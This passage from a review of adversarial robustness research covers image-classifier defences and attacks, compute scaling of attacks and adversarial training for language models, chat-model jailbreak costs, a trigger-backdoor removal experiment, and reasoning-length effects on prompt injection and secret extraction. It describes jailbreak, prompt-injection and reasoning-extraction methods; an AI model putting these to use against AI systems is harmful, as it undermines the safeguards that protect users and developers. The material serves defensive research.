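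The zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting. Partway through an apparently normal run, the network stops resisting multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. Changing just the learning-rate schedule or the number of epochs can trigger it.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with the simplest one-step method and saved copies at short intervals. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with the drop taking only about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so the usual training statistics looked fine. Meanwhile, the cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero, and from then on the network was in effect training on harmless images.

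Pan also explains why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. Moving gradually from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Gradient descent follows the training loss, which gives it almost no signal to move the weights back. The running average changes slowly, and its robustness stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

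Pan's method therefore measures PGD accuracy after each epoch on 1,000 photographs held out from training. If that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Pan combined this with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 1.05 hours of training, the best score of any fast method in the comparison. Multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49% in about two hours.

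The repair is sensitive to its settings. In one run, resetting at a drop of 8 points gave a final score of 50.61%, but waiting for a drop of 10 points let the collapse spread to the running average, and the final score was 7.94%. None of the four final runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method also cannot detect a collapse in which robustness on the test images disappears while the score on the held-out photographs stays high, as happened in another case.

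Failed runs also reduce the time saved. Without the resets, two of Pan's four runs collapsed. A one-hour method that fails half the time takes about two hours, on average, to produce a usable network, as long as multi-step training. Pan and Yao found that results from the random-start method of Wong and colleagues had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, compared with 0.15 for multi-step training with weight averaging.

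Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can also fail elsewhere. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested two established fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and both scored about 1.9% under AutoAttack. Their own method reached 35.54% without any retuning. It adjusts the size of the attack step using gradients that training has already computed:

step = min( 16/255, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

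Here v measures how well the gradient after a step agrees with the gradient before it, averaged over recent batches. Close agreement means that the loss rises in nearly a straight line, so a large step is safe. The method uses the full step size of 16/255 while v is above about 0.68 and cuts it to about 10/255 when v is 0.5. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount up to that size, which avoids the fixed-size changes that caused trouble in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The step size stayed at its maximum after the first few batches on CIFAR-10 but kept changing on PathMNIST. This may be why methods tuned on CIFAR-10 had not needed such an adjustment.

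Fast training would help record-sized networks only modestly. By the Livermore group's count, cutting the attack from ten steps to one would reduce a training step from 27 forward passes to 9. Even if robustness did not fall, spending the saved compute on a run three times as large would add only about 1.2 points by the group's formula. Fast training matters more to a group with a single GPU, which can now test several ideas in a day.

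### Network design and loss functions

In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel looked for design rules that work across datasets. They tested most of their ideas on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, using ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255. The standard ResNet-50 scored 30.59%.

One rule for robustness is to make networks deeper and narrower than usual. Peng and colleagues divided the number of channels by the number of blocks in each stage except the last, then averaged the results. The most robust networks had an average ratio between 7.5 and 13.5, while ResNet-50's is 32. Huang and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10.

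Like Singh and colleagues, the team found that processing the image with overlapping filters works better than dividing it into separate squares, with scores of 33.08% and 31.68% respectively. Replacing the original network's standard activation function with a smooth one, SiLU, brought its score to 34.07%.

Peng and colleagues also tested the module that strengthens or weakens whole channels, which had made robust networks worse in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It added two points in ResNet-50. Peng's team suspects that Huang's version compressed the channel information too much, by a factor of 16 instead of 4. Their tests on WideResNets only partly support this, because the module did harm only at factors above 32.

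Together, the rules raised a ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack from 39.78% to 46.26%. They helped much less on CIFAR-10, where a WideResNet-70-16 rose from 65.02% to 66.33% in one comparison. With 50 million synthetic images, the redesigned network reached 71.07%, 0.38 points above the ordinary WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on the same number of images.

Changing the loss brought a similar gain. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) splits the KL divergence in TRADES into separate terms. With 20 million synthetic images, this change raised WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy on the leaderboard from 67.31% to 67.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%.

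Nobody has found an attack that lowers either score, but both gains could be partly luck. They are about as large as the usual variation between DeepMind's repeated runs, and each comparison uses only one leaderboard entry per method. If the gains are real, each is about as large as the gain from roughly 40% more training compute, judging by the two Livermore networks.

### Add-ons that mislead AutoAttack

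An add-on defence leaves a trained network's weights alone and inserts an extra operation. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from the idea that small variations in a network's internal features carry little useful information but give an attacker room to work. They first run the training images through the network once to find each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The new operation then changes each feature value a before it reaches an activation function:

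a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise stays the same

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and α is 0.25. The operation changes any value between 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.50 and leaves a value of 0.62 unchanged. Collecting the averages took less than two minutes on CIFAR-10. On Livermore's record network, the operation raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points. By the Livermore formula, a gain that large would otherwise take about four times the compute of the record run.

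At least part of the apparent gain comes from the operation blocking gradients. Between 0.40 and 0.60 the output is constant, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, and the zero gradient gives them no direction in which to change a feature in that range, even when a larger change would push the feature out of it.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that their method masks gradients and ran two further tests on a ResNet-18. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the method raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. But Square Attack is a weak test of such a network, since gradient-based attacks cut the unmodified version's accuracy to 49.12%. The team also wrote an adaptive attack that avoided changing features the method would block. It lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, probably because it didn't restore the missing gradients.

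The leaderboard's corrected score came from an attack that restores the gradients. It runs the operation normally on the forward pass but ignores it on the backward pass, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The score fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. On Peng and colleagues' network, the operation had raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the same attack cut it to 68.94%. The operation may therefore have made both networks less robust, possibly because its output jumps at the edge of the blocked range, so a tiny change in a feature can have a larger effect than before.

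A neural-ODE defence failed in a different way. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang and colleagues added a layer that treats a network's features as the starting point of a differential equation and follows the equation for a fixed time. They designed it so that nearby starting points flow towards the same stable point. Close to such a point, a small disturbance δ shrinks roughly as

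δ(t) = δ(0) · e^(λt), with λ negative

If λ were −1, less than 1% of the disturbance would remain after five units of time. In theory, this removes the attacker's change before the network chooses a label.

Kang and colleagues knew that such layers can mask gradients, so they also tried a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples against the network without the extra layer and tests them on the full defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that this check was much weaker than it looked. It used AutoAttack, which returns the original photograph whenever its attack fails. The underlying network was already robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered photographs. AutoAttack also stops as soon as it fools the network it is attacking, so the altered images may only barely fool that network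 and fail on another.

Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of AutoAttack's improved PGD on every image to maximize the loss. On 1,000 test images, the underlying network had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. Adding the ODE layer appeared to raise this to 60.9% when they transferred AutoAttack's images, but accuracy fell to 52.2% when they transferred the images from the stronger 100-step attack. The leaderboard's correction for the version built on DeepMind's network came from a similar attack.

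### Compared with better data and larger runs

The table compares each change with the network it started from. It counts only the lowest robust accuracy that any tester has found.

| Change | Before | First reported | After later attacks | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | −2.4 |
| MeanSparse on the network of Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.1 |
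| MeanSparse on the Livermore network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.6 |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% | 71.07% | +0.4 |
| Decoupled KL loss | 67.31% | 67.73% | 67.73% | +0.4 |
| Compute-optimal network size | 70.69% | 71.59% | 71.59% | +0.9 |
| Seven times the compute | 71.59% | 73.71% | 73.71% | +2.1 |
| Better synthetic images, same compute | 66.10% | 70.69% | 70.69% | +4.6 |

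Better data brought the largest lasting gain and needed no extra training compute, which supports the advice of Debenedetti and colleagues to look beyond compute. But when the training recipe is already good, a small change to the loss or the network's design helps much less than a larger run. Using seven times the compute produced roughly five times the gain of either change.

Small changes can help much more when the starting recipe is weak. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, multi-step training scored 44.33% without weight averaging and 50.49% with it, for about 1% more training time. This gain of 6.16 points is more than four times what DeepMind got from the same change. A group with a basic recipe should therefore adopt the known improvements before paying for a larger network. Groups at the frontier already use most of them.

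Add-ons can still improve clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, another entry on the leaderboard, combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary classifier and needs no further training. It reaches 95.19% clean accuracy, and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to it. The comparable network of Wang and colleagues is one point more robust but has a clean accuracy of 93.25%. The trade may be a good one, but it doesn't raise the robustness record.

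Plans to improve robustness with little extra compute should include testing the result with an adaptive attack. The test need not take much work or compute, since the attack that corrected MeanSparse's score used existing methods and required no retraining.

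## Adversarial training of language models: attacker's compute against defender's

The standard image tests give each classifier a single robustness score. Text has no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit, and an attack's success depends heavily on how long the attacker keeps searching. Studies of language models have therefore measured which side gains when the developer uses more compute for adversarial training and the attacker uses more for the search. In the main study so far, attackers gained at every model size when both sides doubled their compute. Larger models took relatively less compute to defend, which may eventually favour the defender, but the evidence comes from small text classifiers.

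### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can move a pixel value from 120 to 122, but can only swap one token for another, so PGD's small steps don't carry over directly. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, 2024) let the attacker add ten tokens at the end of a text and change nothing else. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising tokens, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. A much weaker attack tries random tokens until one set works. The added text usually looks like gibberish to a person.

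The team, mostly at FAR AI, turned each language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer with one that chooses between two labels. This avoids arguments over whether an attack on a chatbot has really succeeded. The six tasks were:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful?
- Harmless: which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless?
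- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

Attack success rate, the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, converts easily to the measure used for images:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Attacks on Livermore's record network succeed about 21% of the time. The targets in the text studies are lower, at 10% or even 2%, but this doesn't make their models more robust than the image classifiers, because an image attack can alter every pixel, while the text attack in these studies leaves the original words intact.

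The main models came from Pythia, a family of open language models that all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. As classifiers, they have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. For a model with N weights, the rule used earlier for Llama 7B gives the compute for pretraining, the long initial training on general text:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^12 × N FLOPs

A revised version of the study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It added a newer model family (Qwen2.5), a faster attack, and a seventh task made up of requests a chatbot should refuse.

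### Size without adversarial training

Larger models were usually, but not always, harder to fool. On IMDB, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which took about 1,500 times as much compute to pretrain. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion weights than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. These comparisons depend on the strength of the attack, because with enough search steps the success rate approached 100% at every size.

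The attacker's returns are much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

where c and a are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. With a = 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, so a 1% success rate rises to about 9%. Unlike the power law from the 320-model study, this formula can never exceed 100%.

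On IMDB, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that *a* fell by 0.42 for each tenfold increase in model size. If *a* were 1 for one model, it would be 0.58 for a model ten times larger, and ten times the attack compute would multiply the attack's odds of success by 3.8 instead of 10. This benefit of size also varied by task. The fall was 0.33 on Helpful and 0.08 on Spam, where size explained only 9% of the variation in *a*. On WordLength, *a* rose slightly with size.

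### Adversarial training in rounds

Making adversarial text takes far more trial and error than making adversarial images. Each search step tries 128 candidates, so a 64-step search tries more than 8,000 for one text, while the usual image attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes. Running a new attack on every training example, as image researchers do, would take an enormous amount of compute.

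Howe and colleagues reused their adversarial examples instead. In each round of training, they attacked 200 texts and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing clean texts with attacked ones from the pool and favouring attacked texts that were recent or still difficult for the model. The search grew from 8 steps to 64 during training. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which made total compute more similar across model sizes.

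Before adversarial training, a short attack on Spam succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models. After five rounds of training, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. In one comparison, adversarial training with less than 2% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate from 95% to 2%, a bigger improvement than going from the smallest model to the largest had brought on IMDB.

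Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers almost always lose some accuracy on clean images. The threat model probably explains much of this difference, because the attack adds tokens but leaves the original text intact. A model can therefore learn to ignore the added tokens without giving up any evidence it used before.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more FLOPs because each example takes more computation in a larger model. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust during training, but the gap did not widen.

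### The attack-defence slope

The study's main plot puts the two budgets together for the Spam task. The horizontal axis shows the compute spent on adversarial training, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* marks it from 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute. The vertical axis shows how much compute the attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time, with marks from 10^-8 to 10^-6 of pretraining compute. Each of nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion weights, has its own curve. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

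attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^s

where k is a constant for that model. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence forces the attacker to spend twice as much for the same success rate. Every curve had a slope below 1, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much. The published study gives no exact slopes, so the two lower values in this table are only illustrations.

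| Slope | Attack compute needed when defence compute doubles | Attack compute needed when defence compute rises tenfold | Defence compute needed to double the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 2 |
| 0.8 | × 1.7 | × 6.3 | × 2.4 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 | × 4 |

The model with 6.7 billion weights took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs to pretrain. Suppose its developer uses 0.1% of that amount, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs, for adversarial training, and an attacker then needs 10^-7 of the pretraining compute, or 1.2 × 10^15 FLOPs per text, to succeed 2% of the time. These are round numbers from the middle of the axes, not a measured result. If the slope is 0.5 and the developer doubles the adversarial training to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, the attacker needs about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOPs per text. An attacker who also doubles their compute uses 2.4 × 10^15, about 40% more than necessary, and so succeeds more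 than 2% of the time.

In this example the defence takes 10,000 times as much compute as an attack on one text. But the developer trains the model only once, while the attacker uses more compute on every text. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who doesn't care which text works needs about 50 attempts for one success, which brings the ratio down to about 200. An attacker who needs a particular email to get through has to search for longer.

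Neither side needs much money at this scale. At the H100 speed and price used for the lower estimate of the Livermore run, the adversarial training would take 22 GPU-hours and cost about $250. Fifty attacks would take under seven minutes and cost little more than a dollar. Pretraining takes a thousand times as much compute as the adversarial training, but a group that starts from a free, downloadable model doesn't have to pay for it.

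The researchers' view of the balance between attacker and defender changed between versions. The 2024 paper found rough parity on some tasks and an advantage for the attacker on others. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk from October 2024, co-author Adam Gleave said that doubling the adversarial training would double the compute an attacker needs, and that model size didn't change the balance much. In the 2025 version, the researchers report slopes below 1 throughout but are more hopeful about model size. As models grow, their curves move up and to the left, so adversarial training that uses a smaller share of pretraining compute protects against an attack that uses a larger share. If that continued indefinitely, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

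That forecast extrapolates a trend far beyond the models tested, much as the Livermore group's ceiling does for images. Gleave also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers may be willing to spend more to attack them.

### The cost of defence as models grow

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed data released by Howe and colleagues to measure how much adversarial training models of different sizes need before a 128-step attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The success rate also had to stay that low at the next measurement, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. Canale published the method and decision rules before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

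The cost of reaching the target follows

defence compute = b × N^α

where b is a constant. On Spam, with eight models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows in direct proportion to N, so an exponent below 1 means that the defence takes a shrinking share of it. These are the approximate figures for the two ends of the range:

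| | Smallest model | Largest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.6 million | 2.6 billion | 350 |
| Pretraining compute | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 350 |
| Defence compute as a share of pretraining | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| Defence compute | 4 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 35 |

The larger model therefore takes about 35 times as much compute to defend, although its share is a tenth as large. The number of training examples needed falls as N^−0.42, so the largest model needs about a twelfth as many as the smallest. Because the compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N, total compute should grow as about N^0.58, which is consistent with the exponent of 0.60. These exponents quantify the finding that larger models need fewer examples but more compute.

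Other tasks gave lower exponents, but with wide and overlapping intervals.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Share of pretraining needed after a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 40% of the earlier share |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 31% |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 25% |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 22% |

On WordLength, the estimated share still falls, even though size alone had not improved robustness there. But under Canale's stricter rule, which widens the intervals to allow for several analyses, the evidence on this task isn't strong enough to conclude that scale helps.

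The attack used in training mattered more than any of these differences. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens, the gradient-guided attack still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. None of the models tested, whatever their size, reached the 10% target, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

The estimated exponent for Spam stayed between 0.47 and 0.58 when Canale changed the target or the strength of the test attack. It is harder to correct for the original experiment's training schedule, in which the smallest models trained for up to 60 rounds while the attack slowly grew stronger, but the largest faced the full range of attacks within a few rounds. The slow schedule may have made it look as if small models needed more compute to defend than they did, which would make the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all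 trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, so this check provides little evidence about whether the schedule biased the estimate.

The exponent also showed some sign of rising with model size, though this could be chance (p = 0.06). If it does, the share of compute needed for defence would fall more slowly in larger models than the formula predicts, or even start growing.

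### How the two results fit together

Howe and colleagues found that attackers gain at every model size, while Canale found that defence takes relatively less compute as models grow. These results are compatible because Howe and colleagues' slope measures the effect of giving the same model more adversarial training, whereas Canale's exponent compares models of different sizes that all reach the same robustness.

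The compute for one search step is proportional to model size N, and so is the compute for pretraining a Pythia model. A 128-step attack therefore uses about the same share of pretraining compute at every size, so it appears as a horizontal line on the main plot. Larger models' curves cross that line further to the left. Canale's exponent measures the size of this shift, but for a 10% success rate instead of 2%.

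On Spam, defending a model ten times larger takes about four times the compute (10^0.60 ≈ 4), while the same 128-step attack takes ten times the compute. This increase in size therefore favours the defender, even though training the original model for longer would have favoured the attacker.

However, the developer also has to pretrain the larger model, which takes ten times the compute as well. Pretraining makes up well over 99% of the developer's combined compute, so if all of it counts as defence, the attacker's and defender's compute grow at the same rate. A developer who was going to build the larger model anyway does gain an advantage, but making a model larger just for robustness would take a very large amount of compute.

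### Chat models

Neither paper shows how attackers' and defenders' compute compare in open-ended chat. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a chatbot can refuse, answer vaguely, or give part of what an attacker wanted. Howe and colleagues report early results in which larger Qwen2.5 models handled harmful requests better, both before and after an attack, but they give no attack-defence slope for these models.

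The attacker's compute has been measured better than the defender's. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the FLOPs needed to get harmful answers from chat models with up to 8 billion weights. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the average compute spent per request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time an attack had succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests.

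| Type of attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model has about 14 times as many weights, so the compute needed for the gradient-guided search rose somewhat faster than model size. The attacks that used less compute needed only a little more. This may be partly because the totals include the judge, which stays the same size whatever model it is judging. Even so, a defence that makes gradient-guided search take more compute doesn't help much if a template works with a fraction of that compute. At the speed assumed above, an H100 can perform even 400 trillion FLOPs in only about three seconds.

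Further training made one chat model less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, after each stage of its training. After the stage that used example conversations, three attacks succeeded between 31% and 50% of the time within ten steps. After two later stages, they succeeded between 54% and 90% of the time. The study did not vary how much compute went into adversarial training, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders gain faster.

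### Unfamiliar attacks and frontier models

Adversarial training protected Howe and colleagues' models unevenly against attacks that differed from those used in training. Training against the gradient-guided search protected models of every size against a weaker, faster attack. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens near the end of the text instead of right at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, but some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size. The attack-defence slope was also worse for the defender against attacks not used in training.

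In a separate experiment on a different kind of threat, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, so that a trigger in the prompt produced a fixed hostile reply. Training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every size within 256 examples. After training without it, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. This defence too worked much better when the defender knew what to train against, though it wasn't adversarial training in the usual sense.

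Scale may even make some attacks more effective. Howe and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them, and that this works better on larger models that accept longer prompts. There is no particular reason to expect adversarial training on ten added tokens to protect against this attack.

The most capable models available are also much larger than any in these experiments. The largest model in the main plot has 6.7 billion weights, and the largest in Canale's reanalysis has 2.6 billion. Canale warns that the number of weights may no longer be a good measure of size, because many recent large models activate only part of their network for each token. Companies also combine adversarial training with other defences, such as filters on requests and answers, and can use more compute while the model answers.

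A more efficient way of finding adversarial examples could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues suggest searching the model's internal representations instead of its input tokens, which takes less compute and might shift the advantage to the defender, but they have not tested this. In the 2024 talk, Gleave said adversarial training had to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defence, but he urged frontier developers to use it anyway and to test it with more compute than a non-profit like FAR AI could afford.

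## More computation at the time of answering

Adversarial training uses computing power before a model goes into service. A reasoning model can also use more computing power on each answer by generating more intermediate text, called its reasoning, before it replies. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that longer reasoning often reduced the success rate of attacks towards zero without any adversarial training. Other researchers have since confirmed part of this on smaller, downloadable models. They also found that longer reasoning can make attacks more successful, and that it helps little against altered images unless training has already made the model somewhat robust.

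### How longer reasoning can defeat an attack

Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to ignore everything inside a marked block, and then the problem 66 × 53. An attacker who controls the block fills it with 22 multiplication problems, each followed by the answer 42. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI model's reasoning in this situation. The reasoning includes 42 as a possible answer, then returns to the instruction about the block and reaches the correct answer, 3,498. A model that has to reply immediately can't correct itself this way.

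Adversarial training requires developers to choose in advance which attacks to train against. It did not reliably protect Howe and colleagues' text classifiers when the attacker only changed where the added tokens went. Longer reasoning doesn't require developers to anticipate the attacks, and it usually improves ordinary answers too, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images.

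Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to stay safe under attack. It must separate instructions from other text, have rules that cover the case, know those rules, and apply them to inputs unlike any in its training. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps models apply the rules to such inputs, but do not address the other three needs.

### OpenAI's tests on o1

The team tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and a version of o1 that accepts images. It increased the models' reasoning with the same setting that improves their ordinary performance. For most attacks it also varied the attacker's effort, so the results cover different levels of resources on both sides.

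| Attack | Measure of attacker's effort | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False worked examples in a maths prompt | Length of the examples | Success fell towards zero |
| Another language model revises the attack on a maths prompt after each failure | Up to 25 attempts | Success fell |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Number of insertions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
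| Vectors optimised with the model's gradients, in place of words | Number of vectors, their size and optimisation steps | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough vectors still worked |
| 35 known ways of getting harmful answers | Not varied | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Another language model rewrites harmful requests | Up to 25 attempts | Little evidence of any benefit |
| Images altered to fool another company's chatbot | Not varied | Success fell only from 46% to 39% |

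In the maths tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. With very little reasoning, the multiply-by-7 attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack succeeded more often at first, then less often.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16, so the gain was not smooth. When the team replayed successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The published table numbers the levels from 1 to 5 without giving the compute behind them, so it can't show whether doubling the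 reasoning doubles an attacker's work, the comparison Howe and colleagues made for adversarial training.

### Ambiguous rules and wasted reasoning

The success rates that fell towards zero came from tasks with a clear right answer, which harmful requests often lack. StrongREJECT, the collection behind the 35 known attacks, includes a question about how to plagiarise academic work undetected. The model refused to answer it, but when the team asked how people had done this in the past, the model described common methods. The automatic grader counted this as a failure, though Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in the answer.

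In tests with false examples, rephrasing requests in the past tense raised attack success from under 5% to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning didn't clearly help. A language model that could rewrite the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level, usually starting by removing any obvious harmful intent. The team blames a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies more than a lack of robustness. This explanation is plausible for a question about plagiarism, much as some altered CIFAR-10 images no longer showed their original label. But an attacker who gets useful information through a gap in the rules has still succeeded, and longer reasoning doesn't close that gap.

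Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Although longer reasoning helps on average, at all but the lowest setting attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The extra reasoning may not have caused these failures, since difficult cases may produce both.

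### When attackers can read or use the reasoning

OpenAI hid the models' reasoning from the attacker. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the attacker can see it. The Princeton-led group used 12 downloadable reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The researchers fixed the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting the model off at the limit or prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

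With the reasoning hidden, the results broadly matched OpenAI's. QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, ignored instructions planted in its data about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. Its success at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned. The prompts told the models not to follow planted instructions, so the improvement on that test fits Zaremba and colleagues' view that longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has.

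Wu and colleagues then counted a failure whenever forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

A simple calculation shows why. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

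1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 1/10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A longer text contains at least as many leaks as its opening, so some decline was built into the measure. The harm depends on the attacker's aim. A password in visible reasoning is a real leak, but a planted instruction that appears there without affecting the answer may do no harm, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The fall from 90% to below 20% therefore overstates the practical danger of that attack.

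Hiding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the model can act while it reasons, for example by calling other software. The team simulated this by telling models that they could make such calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but about 87% of the time with 8,000. These models had no built-in ability to call software, so the test is only a rough guide to commercial agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Attackers may also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, people extracted it at least ten times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

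### Why altered images are harder

OpenAI's image result needs a different explanation, because nobody was reading the reasoning and the task had a clear answer. McDonald and colleagues at Livermore think the attack had corrupted what the model perceived. In one of their examples, an ordinary vision-language model described an attacked photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. They gave such descriptions to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the object. Longer reasoning did not improve its answers, because the descriptions no longer contained the information it needed.

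They hypothesize that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, because a model trained on altered images can still interpret them well enough to apply its rules. The team compared three versions of the LLaVA chatbot. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE had a short period of it, with a limit of 2/255. Delta2, the fully trained chatbot from *Double Visual Defense*, had much more, with a limit of 8/255.

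In one test, researchers used a PGD attack to try to make models repeat an insulting sentence shown in an image. They added a rule that the model should not be influenced by text in the image. On LLaVA-v1.5, the attacker's loss after 100 steps was 6.4 without the rule and 2.9 with it, so the rule made the attack easier. The rule raised the loss from 7.5 to 9.3 on FARE and from 13.5 to 21.2 on Delta2, making the attack harder. In these runs, the researchers had also written the beginning of a suitable answer for the model, and the rule had little effect without that beginning.

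Another test asked about an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers increased computation by repeating part of the prompt up to five times, which lengthens the model's input rather than its output. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed without the added text and with five repeats. The last column covers a separate test, described below.

| Model | PGD steps, limit 64/255 | PGD steps, limit 16/255 | Accuracy on attacked photographs, without and with reasoning |
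|---|---|---|---|
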